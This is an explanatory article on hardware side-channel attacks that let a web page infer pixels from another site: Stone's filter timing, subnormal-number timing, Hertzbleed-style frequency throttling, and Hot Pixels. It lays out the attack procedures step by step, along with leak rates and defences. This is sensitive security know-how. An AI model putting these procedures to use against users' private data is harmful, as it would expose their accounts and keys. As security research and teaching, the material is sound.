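# GPU pixel stealing through data compression and frequency scaling: Hot Pixels, GPU.zip and what they imply for AI workloads

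## How a web page can learn pixels it is not allowed to read

In a pixel-stealing attack, a program infers the colour of pixels that it is allowed to display or transform but not to read. It measures a side channel, which is a by-product of the computer's work on the image, such as the time the work takes, and the attacker works out the colour from that measurement. Most of the research concerns web browsers, where a page from one site can display a page from another, such as a user's account page, without being able to read it.

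The first pixel-stealing attacks, in 2013, relied on browser code that ran faster on some images than on others. Browser makers spent several years removing those differences. In 2023, two papers revived pixel stealing by exploiting the behaviour of graphics hardware. *Hot Pixels*, by Taneja, Kim and colleagues, used changes in clock speed, and *GPU.zip*, by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, used image compression inside the graphics processor. Both attacks reuse most of the 2013 design.

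### Drawing a page

A graphics processor, or GPU, handles graphics and other arithmetic that repeats the same operation on many numbers in parallel. An integrated GPU shares a chip and main memory with the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, while a discrete GPU has its own chip and memory.

To show a page, a browser runs the page's JavaScript, works out where each element goes, paints the elements as arrays of pixels and combines these into one picture. Modern browsers give much of the painting and combining to the GPU, which reads and writes two-dimensional pixel buffers called surfaces. A blur, for instance, reads one surface and writes another, so a chain of effects leaves intermediate surfaces in memory. The last surface, the framebuffer, holds what appears on the screen.

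Most screens refresh 60 times a second, which leaves about 16.7 milliseconds (ms) to draw each frame. If drawing takes longer, the next frame comes late. A page can detect the delay with requestAnimationFrame, a standard JavaScript function that runs the page's own code just before the browser paints each frame. Browser makers added the function for smooth animation, but *Pixel Perfect Timing Attacks with HTML5* (Stone, 2013) pointed out that it also lets any page time the browser's drawing work, which had been hard to do before.

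### Why a page may transform what it cannot read

The same-origin policy is a browser rule that prevents one site's pages from reading the content of another's. Without it, any page a user opened could read their email in the background.

The policy does allow one web page to display another in a frame called an iframe, which sites use for things like comment boxes and embedded videos. When the browser fetches the framed page, it may send the user's cookies, the small pieces of data that let a site recognise a logged-in user. The frame then shows what that user would see on a direct visit, perhaps including a name or an account number. The enclosing page's script cannot read the framed page's source code or its pixels.

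The enclosing page can still crop, stretch or rotate the frame, and it can apply SVG filters, which are image effects such as blurs, blends and colour changes. The browser draws the filtered picture on the screen but returns no pixel values to the script, so the rule still appears to hold.

*On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, by Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, quotes a stricter 2012 draft of the filter standard, under which a filter on a frame from another site would have received a blank image as its input. A later draft replaced this with a requirement that each filter take the same time whatever the image. Much of the subsequent history follows from that change, because the timing requirement turned out to be far harder to satisfy.

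Site settings and browser cookie rules both limit the attack. A site can tell browsers not to let other sites frame it, and GPU.zip reports that most modern sites that display sensitive content do so. Hot Pixels notes that Safari sends no cookies to a frame from another site, so the frame contains nothing private. Even in Safari, a page can learn which sites the user has visited by applying filters to its own links, because browsers colour visited links differently.

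### Stone's attack

In 2013 Firefox still ran its SVG filters on the CPU. Stone searched the source code for filters with shortcuts that depended on the image, and found one in feMorphology, which makes lines thicker or thinner. The filter slides a square window across the image and replaces each pixel with the darkest one in the window. To avoid checking every pixel in the window each time, Firefox stored the position of the darkest one. While that pixel remained inside the window, the code checked only the new column at the right edge. Once the window had moved past it, the code searched the entire window again.

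The filter never has to run the full search on an image of one colour. For an image of 320 by 240 pixels and a window 15 pixels wide, Stone counted 1,152,000 comparisons in the best case and 17,280,000 in the worst, 15 times as many. With settings chosen to widen the gap, the filter took 35 ms on a plain black image and 124 ms on random noise.

That is a difference between smooth and noisy images, whereas the attacker needs one between black and white. The attack closes the gap by multiplying the unknown colour with a picture of noise. Black counts as zero, so black times noise is black. White counts as one, so white times noise is noise. The whole procedure then runs as follows:

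1. Time the filter several times on a pixel known to be white and on one known to be black, and note the two averages.
2. Load the target site in an iframe and apply a threshold filter, which turns every pixel either black or white.
3. Crop the frame to a single pixel and enlarge that pixel into a square about 100 pixels wide, with smoothing switched off.
4. Multiply the square with the noise picture and run feMorphology on the result.
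5. Measure how long the frame took to draw, decide which of the two averages is closer, and move on to the next pixel.

The enlargement in step 3 is needed because filtering one pixel takes far too little time. All jobs that finish within 16 ms look the same to the page, so the attacker has to make the work large enough that at least one of the colours takes longer than one frame. The threshold in step 2 discards the original shades, but an attacker can recover the exact value by repeating the measurement with different thresholds. *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, a 2023 paper on clock speed by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, confirmed that this works for a single colour channel.

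Stone's demonstration rebuilt a small picture of a few characters in about 60 seconds, with a few pixels wrong. An attacker who knows the font, size and position of the text can read it faster by choosing pixels that are black in half of the possible characters and white in the other half. Each reading then halves the candidates, so identifying one of N possible characters takes only log₂ N pixels, or four for the 16 hexadecimal digits. Stone's program read about one such digit per second. However, one wrong pixel now gives a wrong character, so each pixel may need several readings.

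At that time, Firefox also let a page frame another page's source code, which often contains security tokens, the secret strings that authorise actions on a user's account. A token is only a few dozen characters long and much more useful to an attacker than a blurry picture.

### Constant-time code and floating-point numbers

Stone had reported the filter problem to Mozilla in December 2011, and Firefox 22 removed the timing difference in feMorphology. The remedy was constant-time code, a technique from cryptography, where programmers had long known that running time can reveal a key. The instructions and memory accesses in such code do not depend on secret data, so it has no shortcuts for easy inputs and no branches such as "if the pixel is black, do this instead".

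In the discussion of the bug, Stone had proposed a simpler fix, forbidding all filters on content from other sites. According to Andrysco and colleagues, most participants preferred to write constant-time versions of the filters for the CPU and eventually move the filters to the GPU. One developer, Benoit Jacob, objected that there was no particular reason to expect constant running times from a GPU when a CPU did not have them.

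In 2015 Andrysco and colleagues showed that removing the branches had not been enough, because a single instruction can take longer on some numbers than on others. Their attack uses floating-point numbers, which computers use to store fractions and very large or small values. Each has a sign, significant digits and an exponent. The digits normally start with an implicit 1, but for values extremely close to zero (below about 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format) the exponent cannot go any lower, so the digits start with 0 instead. These values, called subnormal numbers, are so rare that many processors handle them with a separate, slower method. On one Intel Core i7, multiplying two normal numbers took 4 clock cycles, while multiplying by a subnormal number took over 200.

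The attack keeps Stone's procedure but uses a different filter, feConvolveMatrix, which multiplies neighbouring pixels by a small table of numbers that the page supplies and adds up the products. Andrysco and colleagues filled the table with a subnormal value. The processor runs the same instructions for black and white pixels, but it takes longer on white ones because multiplying a subnormal value by a normal number is slower than multiplying it by zero.

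The researchers tested the attack on a black-and-white checkerboard of 48 by 48 pixels (2,304 in total), enlarging each pixel to a square 200 pixels wide. On the 64-bit versions of Firefox 23 to 27, the attack took a little over two minutes and typically misread fewer than a dozen pixels. On the 32-bit versions, it took between five and a half and seven and a quarter minutes. Some of the 32-bit runs had many more errors, which the researchers traced to bad calibration in those runs.

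Browser makers responded in different ways, and *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels* (Kohlbrenner and Shacham, 2017) tested their defenses. Firefox had replaced floating-point arithmetic in many filters with fixed-point arithmetic, which uses only whole-number instructions. (Kohlbrenner and Shacham found that Firefox had no GPU support for its filters, although Andrysco and colleagues had believed that it moved them to the GPU in version 28.) The fixed-point filters resisted the attack, but the two researchers could still use a lighting filter that Mozilla had not yet converted. With it they read pixels with over 99% accuracy at an average of 17 ms each, which is about as fast as an attack of this design can go at 60 frames a second.

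Google's Chrome instead set two processor flags that make the CPU treat subnormal numbers as zero. The flags worked when they were on, but Chrome did not set them for filters due to run on the GPU. A page could supply a filter too large for the GPU, and Chrome would send it back to the CPU with the flags still off. Safari had no defence, and an adapted version of the 2015 attack worked against it. The researchers' project page, *Benchmarking Tools*, lists fixes in Firefox 52, Chromium 60 (the open-source base of Chrome) and Safari 10.1.2.

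Kohlbrenner and Shacham concluded that the timing of floating-point arithmetic varies too much for any code whose timing must stay secret. They found that division was also slower with subnormal numbers on an Nvidia graphics card, while the timing of addition, subtraction and multiplication did not vary. No Chrome filter on the GPU performed enough divisions for an attack, but they argued, much as Jacob had, that the measurement should rule out moving filters to the GPU as a defence in itself.

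By early 2023, Chrome had moved all SVG filters to the GPU by default, using code that took the same time for a black pixel as for a white one under ordinary conditions. Safari still ran its filters on the CPU.

### What constant-time code does not control

Constant-time code runs the same instructions whatever the data, but the energy those instructions use still depends on the data. Researchers describe this dependence with two counts.

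The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it, so binary 0111 has weight 3 and 0100 has weight 1. A screen pixel normally has three colour values (red, green and blue) of eight bits each. White sets all three to 11111111 and has weight 24, while black has weight 0. Between these extremes, a brighter pixel can have a lower weight. A mid-grey with all three values at 127 (01111111) has weight 21, but the barely lighter grey at 128 (10000000) has weight 3. This is one more reason for an attacker to turn every pixel black or white first.

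The Hamming distance between two values is the number of positions in which their bits differ. Shifting 00001111 one place to the left gives 00011110. Both values have weight 4, but the distance between them is 2 because they differ in two positions. Distance matters because a circuit uses energy when its bits change, for instance when a new value overwrites an old one. Weight and distance often rise together. Processing an all-black image keeps both near zero, while random noise makes both high.

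Differences in energy use matter to browser users because dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) lets software detect them without a probe on the circuit board. DVFS continually adjusts a chip's voltage and clock speed to its workload and to its limits on power and temperature. When a heavy workload reaches one of those limits, the chip throttles, or lowers its clock speed. Data that takes more energy to process can therefore cause more throttling. As Wang and colleagues point out, one hertz is one cycle per second, so a change in clock speed directly changes running time. The same 100 million cycles take 25 ms at 4 gigahertz and about 25.6 ms at 3.9.

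Memory traffic provides a separate route. Moving image data between a processor and main memory (DRAM) is slow, so graphics chips avoid some of this movement with lossless compression, which lets the hardware restore every pixel exactly. Compression works well on regular images and hardly at all on noise, so a regular image causes less DRAM traffic, and heavy traffic can delay other work. Stone's multiplication trick produces both kinds of input by turning a black pixel into a plain black surface and a white one into noise. The hardware applies the compression that matters here without any request from the program, and the program cannot see it. *EXAM* (2025) follows the same route and describes pixel stealing on Apple's M-series chips despite constant-time filters.

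### Comparing attacks: the leak rate

Published attacks differ both in speed and in accuracy, and neither figure is much use alone. An attack that guesses at random is right half the time at any speed one likes. The leak rate combines the two as information gained per second:

leak rate = (1 − H(p)) / t

Here t is the number of seconds per pixel and p is the accuracy, the share of pixels that the attack gets right. H is the binary entropy function from information theory,

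H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which measures in bits how much uncertainty remains about a yes-or-no question when the answer at hand is right with probability p. A black-or-white pixel starts out as one bit of uncertainty. After the measurement H(p) of it remains, and the attacker has gained the rest.

The information gained per pixel falls quickly as accuracy drops. A pixel yields a full bit at 100% accuracy, about 0.53 bits at 90%, 0.19 at 75%, and only 0.03 at 60%. An attack with 60% accuracy therefore has to read roughly 18 pixels to learn as much as an attack with 90% accuracy learns from one. The formula gives about 17 bits per second for Andrysco and colleagues' attack on 64-bit Firefox 27, which took 2.21 minutes and made two errors on average. It gives about 54 bits per second for Kohlbrenner and Shacham's attack on Firefox, which took 17 ms per pixel and was 99% accurate.

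The formula assumes that black and white pixels are equally common, which is true of a checkerboard but not of most web pages. On a page that is 90% white, a program that always answers "white" is 90% accurate without measuring anything, yet the formula would give it a leak rate of about half a bit per pixel. The formula therefore overstates the leak rate for text on a plain background.

The formula also assumes that errors are symmetric (black turns into white as often as the reverse) and independent from one pixel to the next. Neither assumption held in the Firefox measurements. On 64-bit Firefox 27, all of the errors were white pixels that the attack read as black. Every pixel it read as white was therefore correct, and an attacker who knew this would have learned slightly more than the formula gives. On 32-bit Firefox, the errors came in clusters, and a few badly calibrated runs accounted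 for nearly all of them, so an average over all runs doesn't match the error rate of either the good runs or the bad ones.

The leak rate is a theoretical upper limit on reliable information under these assumptions, and no attack converts all of it into readable text. A sender on a noisy line can add redundancy so that the receiver can repair errors, but the attacker doesn't control what the framed page displays, so they can only measure the same pixel again, which takes more time, or guess from the neighbouring pixels.

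## CPU clock speed as a signal of what the integrated GPU computes

Researchers used data-dependent clock speed to steal cryptographic keys before they used it to steal pixels. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that a CPU near its power limit runs at a slightly different speed depending on the data it processes, so even constant-time code can take longer on some inputs. *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same group, showed that the CPU's speed can also depend on the data the integrated GPU processes. Its attack read pixels in Chrome by tracking how the CPU's speed changed while the GPU drew them.

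### How a power limit turns power into time

A modern CPU can draw far more power than its cooling system can handle for long. Intel's i7-8700, a desktop processor, can draw up to 120 watts (W) but is limited to 65 W for sustained work, according to a later talk by Wang and colleagues.

For *Hertzbleed*, Wang and colleagues measured how throttling sets in on a similar processor, the i7-9700. When they ran a mixture of integer and floating-point arithmetic on every core, the CPU held 4.5 gigahertz (GHz) for about eight seconds, then kept switching between 3.9 and 4.0 GHz. With integer arithmetic alone, which takes less power, it held 4.5 GHz for ten seconds, then switched between 4.0 and 4.1 GHz.

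The researchers then ran the same instructions on different data. A loop shifted the bits of a 64-bit number that contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The CPU switched between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz in each case, but it spent more time at the lower speed when the number had more ones. In further tests, the number of ones (Hamming weight) changed the power draw by up to 1.11 W, and the number of bits that differed between successive values (Hamming distance) changed it by up to 0.75 W. The two effects added up. The position of the ones also changed the power draw, by up to 0.12 W.

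*Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack*, by Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Intel (2022), shows most clearly that the timing difference depends on the power limit. The researchers ran 2.8 billion multiplications of a fixed number by either zero or a value with half its bits set to one. When the power limit was too high to reach, the run with the nonzero value drew more power, but both runs took the same time. When the researchers lowered the limit to 8 W, both runs drew 8 W, and the nonzero run took longer.

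In their talk, Wang and colleagues broke running time down into three factors:

seconds per program = instructions per program × cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

A program's running time depends on how many instructions it executes, how many clock cycles each instruction takes, and how long each cycle lasts. Earlier timing attacks exploited the first two. The filter in Stone's attack ran more instructions on noise, and subnormal numbers made individual instructions take more cycles. Constant-time code removes both differences, but throttling still changes the length of each cycle.

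The CPU adjusts its speed according to its total power use over millions of cycles, so a secret bit has a measurable effect only if it changes a great many operations. Wang and colleagues found such a case in SIKE, a method for exchanging encryption keys that was then a candidate for a US standard. The attacker sends a server a crafted message to test a guess about the next bit of the server's secret key. If the guess is right, one step of the server's calculation produces a zero, and the rest keeps producing zeros. Processing zeros takes less power, so the CPU runs faster and the reply comes sooner.

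For 300 simultaneous requests, the researchers counted a total of 660.2 ms or less as a right guess and 662.5 ms or more as a wrong one, a gap of only about a third of a percent. They repeated the measurement 400 times for each bit. They recovered the full key in 36 hours from Cloudflare's version of SIKE and in 89 hours from Microsoft's, although both were constant-time code. Intel lists all of its processors as affected, and the researchers reproduced the attack on AMD's Ryzen processors.

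Other cryptographers soon broke SIKE in an unrelated way, so it was unclear whether Hertzbleed threatened anything else. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues found the same kind of leak in a constant-time version of ECDSA, a common signature scheme, though collecting enough signatures to get the key would take over 200 days. They also decrypted a message protected by another scheme, Classic McEliece, after 17.5 days of requests over a local network. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes another attack that reveals partial information about the secret calculations in Kyber, a newer encryption scheme.

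### One power budget for the CPU and the GPU

The pixel attack works because an integrated GPU shares a power budget with the CPU. Intel (2026) states in the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors that the chip keeps the combined power budget of all its active circuits within a single limit, and that the CPU and graphics cores can run above their base speeds only while the chip is below its power, temperature and current limits. When the GPU uses more power, less remains for the CPU, so a busy CPU has to slow down.

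Earlier research had found leaks between the CPU and GPU through other shared parts. *Leaky Buddies* (Dutta, 2020) demonstrated two covert channels, which let a program on the CPU and a cooperating program on the GPU communicate secretly. The first used the last-level cache, the largest memory on the chip, and the second used the ring bus that connects both processors to this cache. Giving each processor its own cache would close the first channel but would not stop a leak through the power budget.

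Wang and colleagues tested the power route on Intel processors and published detailed measurements for the i7-8700. They kept all CPU cores busy with the same matrix calculation throughout, so that the chip stayed at its limit. Meanwhile the GPU ran small test programs, called kernels, one doing integer arithmetic and another doing floating-point arithmetic. The floating-point kernel used more GPU power, and the CPU ran more slowly while it was running.

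That test showed only that the CPU's speed depends on the kind of work the GPU does. In the second test, the researchers kept the integer kernel and changed one operand. The GPU repeatedly multiplied 1 by either 1 or a 64-bit number made up entirely of ones, so the operand's Hamming weight was either 1 or 64. With the higher Hamming weight, the GPU used more power and the CPU's clock speed fell.

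The CPU and GPU interacted in the same way in both cases, and the GPU's clock speed did not depend on the operand, so the researchers concluded by elimination that the GPU's power use alone changed the CPU's speed. They did not report a run in which the processor could not reach its power limit, the test Liu and colleagues had used to confirm the cause for the CPU. Still, the explanation is consistent with Intel's account of the shared power budget, and the measurements (GPU power, GPU speed and CPU speed) came directly from the hardware's counters.

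### From a pixel to a count

To use this effect on a web page, an attacker needs image processing that takes noticeably more power for one colour than for the other. The attack begins like Stone's: it isolates one pixel of the framed page, turns it black or white and enlarges it. Here the enlarged pixel fills a square of 2,000 by 2,000, or four million copies. A blending filter called feComposite then combines the square with an image of random colours:

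result = 0.98 × pixel × noise + 0.01 × noise

A black pixel leaves only 0.01 × noise, which is almost black, while a white pixel leaves 0.99 × noise. Colour values have eight bits, and those from a black pixel never exceed 3, so at most two of their bits are ones, compared with an average of four in a random value. A chain of Gaussian blur filters then processes the square, which amplifies the difference in power. On the i7-8700, the GPU drew clearly more power when the pixel was white, and the CPU ran more slowly.

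The researchers also checked whether the filters themselves took longer for one colour. They did not: drawing took about 61.2 ms for black and for white, and the GPU's clock speed was the same. A page that timed the drawing, as in the earlier attacks, would have learned nothing. (In the attack by Taneja and colleagues, the GPU's own speed changes, so the page can still time the filters.)

A web page cannot read the CPU's clock speed directly, so it estimates the speed by counting. One JavaScript thread adds 1 to a counter as fast as it can and keeps checking Date.now, a clock that advances once per millisecond. Each time the clock advances, the thread stores the count and starts again from zero. Other threads do multiplications on every core to keep the CPU under high load.

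A white pixel becomes noise, which raises the GPU's power use. The chip then lowers the CPU's speed to stay within the shared power budget, so the loop reaches a lower count in each millisecond. The count could also fall for other reasons, such as competition for memory, but the researchers had also measured the CPU's clock speed directly while the same filters ran.

Wang and colleagues imitated this small difference in CPU speed by locking the CPU at 88% and then at 90% of its maximum. At around 13,500 counts per millisecond, that is a change of roughly 300 counts. JavaScript's second clock, performance.now, had ten times the resolution in the version of Chrome they used, but it worked less well. Chrome ran much more internal code each time the loop checked it, so the loop reached only a few hundred counts between ticks, and the two speeds were hard to tell apart.

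### Speed and accuracy

In the full attack, the attacking page sets its thresholds by measuring a known black page and a known white page. It then runs the filters on each unknown pixel for a fixed time and compares the counts with the thresholds. On the i7-8700, it spent 0.8 seconds on each pixel, enough for about 13 passes through the filters and 800 counts.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a black-and-white checkerboard of 48 by 48 pixels, using Chrome 107 on several computers. The leak rates in the table follow from their results and the formula in the previous section.

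| Processor | Operating system | Seconds per pixel | Error rate | Leak rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-8700 | Ubuntu 22.04 | 0.86 | 0.65% | 1.10 |
| Intel i7-8700 | Windows 10 | 2.59 | 4.68% | 0.28 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 4800U | Ubuntu 22.04 | 2.88 | 1.95% | 0.30 |
| Intel i7-10510U | ChromeOS | 2.50 | 9.46% | 0.22 |
| Intel i7-9750H | Windows 11 | 3.07 | 3.56% | 0.25 |
| Intel i7-10850H | Windows 10 | 2.96 | 2.43% | 0.28 |
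| Intel i7-10510U | Ubuntu 22.04 | 1.46 | 2.47% | 0.57 |

In the best case, the accuracy is 99.35%, which leaves about 0.057 bits of uncertainty per pixel. At 0.86 seconds per pixel, the attack leaks (1 − 0.057) / 0.86, or about 1.1 bits per second. That is roughly a fifteenth of the rate of the 2015 attack on 64-bit Firefox and a fiftieth of that of the 2017 attack.

The paper contains two errors that could mislead readers comparing attacks. The text gives the best error rate as 0.06%, but the table gives 0.65%, which corresponds to 15 wrong pixels out of 2,304. The introduction also gives the speed as one to three pixels per second, but the measurements show one to three seconds per pixel.

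The researchers attributed the differences between machines to how much the clock speed fluctuates. Some of their laptops had a power limit of only 15 W and moved between many speeds, which made the counts noisier. Heat and power limits cannot be the whole explanation, because the two i7-8700 results come from the same model of desktop computer, yet the attack took three times as long under Windows as under Ubuntu and made seven times as many errors. The researchers also adjusted the attack for different machines, such as by changing the number of filter layers, so the table does not isolate the effect of the processor or the operating system.

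At these speeds, recovering the checkerboard takes between 33 minutes and almost two hours. The researchers also recovered the letters "S&P" from a framed conference website, at 1.13 seconds per pixel on the i7-8700. At that rate, a line of text 100 pixels wide and 10 pixels high would take about 19 minutes. The attacker's page would have to stay open and keep every CPU core busy the whole time.

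## Hot Pixels: power, heat and clock speed of GPUs

Wang and colleagues inferred what the GPU was processing from the CPU's clock speed. In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja and colleagues showed that the GPU's own clock speed also depends on its data, so a web page can time how long the GPU takes to draw. The two groups worked independently and at the same time, according to the project page *Hertzbleed Attack*.

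Most earlier research on clock speed used Intel computers with good cooling and an ample power supply. Taneja and colleagues tested phones, thin laptops and desktop graphics cards, and found that a device's power, temperature or clock speed can reveal the work it is doing, depending on which limit the device reaches.

### Power, temperature and clock speed

A chip that runs faster uses more power, and more power produces more heat. Under a long, heavy load, the chip therefore reaches a limit on its power, its temperature or the clock speed itself. It then holds that quantity roughly constant, while the other two vary with the work. Taneja and colleagues classify devices by the limit they reach:

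| Type of device | Roughly constant | Varies with the work |
|---|---|---|
| Power-constrained | Power | Clock speed and temperature |
| Thermally constrained | Temperature | Clock speed and power |
| Frequency-constrained | Clock speed | Power and temperature |

Power-constrained and thermally constrained devices throttle, which changes how long a calculation takes, so a web page can detect the effect by timing the calculation. A frequency-constrained device has enough power and cooling to stay at its top speed, so an attacker would have to read its power or temperature from the chip's sensors, which a web page cannot do.

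Power limits take effect almost at once, but heat builds up slowly. On a MacBook Air with Apple's M1 chip, the CPU ran at full speed for about 300 seconds when storing data, and about 3,000 seconds when multiplying integers, before throttling. Its temperature then settled at around 93 °C.

### The same chip with different cooling

The limit depends on the whole device as well as the chip. The researchers showed this by running two kernels on the M1's GPU, one that divided floating-point numbers and one that multiplied them. They used four levels of cooling: a MacBook Air, which has no fan; a MacBook Air on a cooling pad; a MacBook Pro, which has fans; and a Mac mini, which has more powerful ones. Each cell below gives the average for division, then for multiplication.

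| Machine | Temperature (°C) | Clock speed (GHz) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air | 92 / 92 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 5.1 / 5.4 |
| MacBook Air on a cooling pad | 97 / 97 | 1.12 / 1.20 | 9.3 / 9.6 |
| MacBook Pro | 89 / 86 | 1.28 / 1.28 | 12.1 / 10.7 |
| Mac mini | 64 / 59 | 1.28 / 1.28 | 11.9 / 10.5 |

In the MacBook Pro and the Mac mini, the GPU stayed at its top speed with both kernels but used more power and ran hotter during division. In the MacBook Air, the GPU reached the same temperature with both kernels but ran more slowly during division.

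Division used more power than multiplication in the machines with fans but less in the MacBook Air, where the chip had slowed division down further. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a rule such as "division means higher power" that works on one machine will work on another.

Two kernels produced the same temperature while using different amounts of power. Hot Pixels reports a similar result on the M1's CPU and offers the hypothesis that some operations concentrate their heat in a small part of the chip, which is harder to cool. The temperature limit also varies, since the GPU ran hotter on the cooling pad than off it.

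### Two graphics cards

The researchers also tested two discrete GPUs, both with strong fans. AMD's Radeon RX 6600 reached its 100 W power limit. It ran at about 2.5 GHz for the lightest kernels, such as integer addition, and at 2.16 GHz for integer division.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 ran every kernel at 1.905 GHz, above its nominal range of 1.32 to 1.78 GHz, but its power use varied between roughly 120 and 130 W. Floating-point division and multiplication were easy to tell apart by power, but integer and floating-point addition were not.

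How a GPU leaks data therefore depends on more than whether it has a fan. The RTX 3060 leaks through temperature and power, as TechSpot, a technology news site, reported of actively cooled desktop CPUs and GPUs, but the RX 6600 also leaks through its clock speed. An Intel Iris Xe GPU in a laptop with a fan kept switching between two clock speeds, presumably to stay below 100 °C.

### The effect of the data

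These tests compared different operations, but a pixel attack has to distinguish between different data processed by the same operations. Taneja and colleagues first tested whether this was possible on CPUs, using a loop that repeatedly added either 0 or 1 to a number. Adding 0 changes nothing, while adding 1 flips bits each time.

On the M1 MacBook Air, the CPU settled at 2.88 GHz when it added 0 and at 2.85 GHz when it added 1. On the MacBook Pro, the speeds were nearly the same, but the average temperature was 74.3 °C for 0 and 75.2 °C for 1. Google's Pixel 6 Pro phone settled at 2.7 GHz in both cases, but it began to throttle after 290 seconds when adding 0 and after 180 seconds when adding 1. Over 70 runs, it consistently throttled sooner when adding 1, so the time before throttling revealed which number the loop was adding.

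On the GPUs, the researchers tested Hamming distance and Hamming weight separately. For Hamming distance, a kernel took a 32-bit number whose lower half was all ones and shifted it left and then back. Each place shifted changes two bits in each direction, so the total distance ranges from 0 to 64 for shifts of 0 to 16 places. For Hamming weight, a kernel applied bitwise AND to two identical numbers, and the researchers varied the number of ones in them from 0 to 32.

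They waited for each GPU to settle, averaged its sensor readings and calculated how closely the readings followed the data. The correlation coefficients below range from −1, where the reading falls in a perfectly straight line as the distance or weight rises, to 1, where the reading rises in a perfectly straight line.

| GPU | Test | Clock speed | Power | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 (MacBook Air) | Hamming distance | −0.951 | −0.971 | Not given |
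| Apple M1 (MacBook Air) | Hamming weight | −0.961 | −0.963 | Not given |
| AMD RX 6600 | Hamming distance | −0.994 | 0.663 | 0.798 |
| AMD RX 6600 | Hamming weight | −0.982 | 0.985 | 0.740 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | Hamming distance | Constant | 0.964 | 0.914 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | Hamming weight | Constant | 0.878 | 0.716 |

The signs fit the three types of device. The M1 lowered its clock speed and power to hold its temperature steady, the RX 6600 lowered its clock speed to hold its power steady, and the RTX 3060 kept its clock speed while its power and temperature rose. The RX 6600's power still varied slightly, rising from 97.5 to 98.1 W in the Hamming-weight test.

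A correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, and the RX 6600's clock speed changed by only about 2% over the full range of either test. The researchers also averaged the readings (over 20 seconds in the Hamming-distance test), which removes much of the noise that an attacker has to deal with.

On the M1's CPU, the clock speed fell when successive inputs or successive outputs of an instruction differed in more bits (a greater Hamming distance), with correlations of about −0.97 for each. The two effects added up. The Hamming distance between an instruction's own input and output had no clear effect, and neither did the number of ones in its operands (their Hamming weight) when the operands stayed the same.

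### Web pages and sensor readings

In all of these experiments, the researchers read the chip's sensors with a program on the device itself. Two of the three attacks they went on to build do not need the sensors:

| Attack | What the attacker runs | What the attacker measures | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel stealing in Chrome | A web page | Time to draw filtered frames | GPU |
| Finding visited sites in Safari | A web page | Time to draw filtered frames | CPU |
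| Recognising websites on a Mac | A program on the computer | Clock speed and power from sensors | GPU |

Some press reports mixed these up. Tom's Hardware's *'Hot Pixel' Attack Steals Data From Apple, Intel, Nvidia, and AMD Chips* stated that the attack requires data from the computer's internal sensors, and concluded that the attacker needs direct access to the system. That applies only to the attack that recognises websites. TechSpot attributed the pixel attack to leaks through the CPU's clock speed, but Chrome ran its filters on the GPU. (Wang and colleagues' attack does use the CPU's speed, which may be how the confusion arose.)

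### Reading pixels in Chrome

The pixel attack worked in Chrome 108 with its default settings. It begins like Stone's attack, except that the page enlarges the isolated black or white pixel until it fills the browser window.

Next the page applies a stack of Gaussian blurs and colour-matrix filters. A colour-matrix filter calculates each pixel's new red, green and blue values by multiplying the old ones by a table of numbers. The filters' only purpose is to keep the GPU calculating with the pixel's colour until it reaches its power or temperature limit. Since white has the higher Hamming weight, the researchers expected the GPU to throttle more on white and take longer to draw it.

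Taneja and colleagues describe no step that multiplies the pixel by noise, which Stone and Wang and colleagues both used. The attack also needs no busy threads on the CPU and no counting loop. The page reads the time from requestAnimationFrame and works as follows:

1. It applies the filters to pixels that it knows to be black or white and records how long the frames take.
2. From these times it sets a threshold between the two colours.
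3. It applies the same filters to the unknown pixel, draws 200 to 400 frames and measures the interval between them.
4. It classifies the pixel as black or white by comparing the measured time with the threshold.

The page needs so many frames because the difference in a single frame is too small for the browser's clock to measure. In a separate test on the RX 6600, 250 frames of either colour took between about 7.5 and 7.7 seconds, so black and white differed by at most about a millisecond per frame on average.

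The device must also have reached a steady state before the attack starts. A power-constrained GPU reaches it almost immediately. On a thermally constrained one, the page has to run the filters until the temperature stops rising, because a threshold set while the chip is still warming up would soon be wrong.

### Speed and accuracy

The researchers used the attack to copy a picture of the Chrome logo on seven devices. The times and accuracies below come from Hot Pixels, and the leak rates are calculated with the formula given earlier.

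| Device | Seconds per pixel | Accuracy | Leak rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon RX 6600 | 8.1 | 94.0% | 0.083 |
| Google Pixel 6 Pro | 9.6 | 81.8% | 0.033 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 0.022 |
| Intel Iris Xe (i7-1280P) | 22.6 | 77.0% | 0.010 |
| OnePlus 10 Pro | 18.9 | 70.0% | 0.006 |
| Apple MacBook Air (M2) | 20.8 | 67.0% | 0.004 |
| Apple MacBook Air (M1) | 22.4 | 60.0% | 0.001 |

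The attack read pixels less than three times as fast on the RX 6600 as on the M1, but it leaked information about 64 times as fast because its readings were more accurate. A pixel read at 94% accuracy, as on the RX 6600, yields 0.67 bits, while one read at 60% accuracy, as on the M1, yields only 0.03. Even if errors were independent, an attacker would have to read each pixel on the M1 nearly 60 times and take the majority result to reach 94% accuracy, which would take over 20 minutes per pixel.

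Taneja and colleagues put the leak rate at about 0.1 bits per second, a figure that press reports repeated. This is close to the number of pixels per second on the faster devices, so it doesn't account for wrong guesses. With errors counted, even the RX 6600 leaks slightly less than that. The researchers describe their rate as a lower bound and leave faster attacks to future work.

The accuracies also depend on the picture. If 60% of the logo's pixels were white, a program that always output "white" would be as accurate as the attack on the M1. The researchers judged the copies partly by eye and considered 70% to 90% accuracy enough to recover the image. Both MacBooks fell below that range. A few errors make a smooth area look grainy, but an outline disappears only if the attack misreads nearly every pixel along it.

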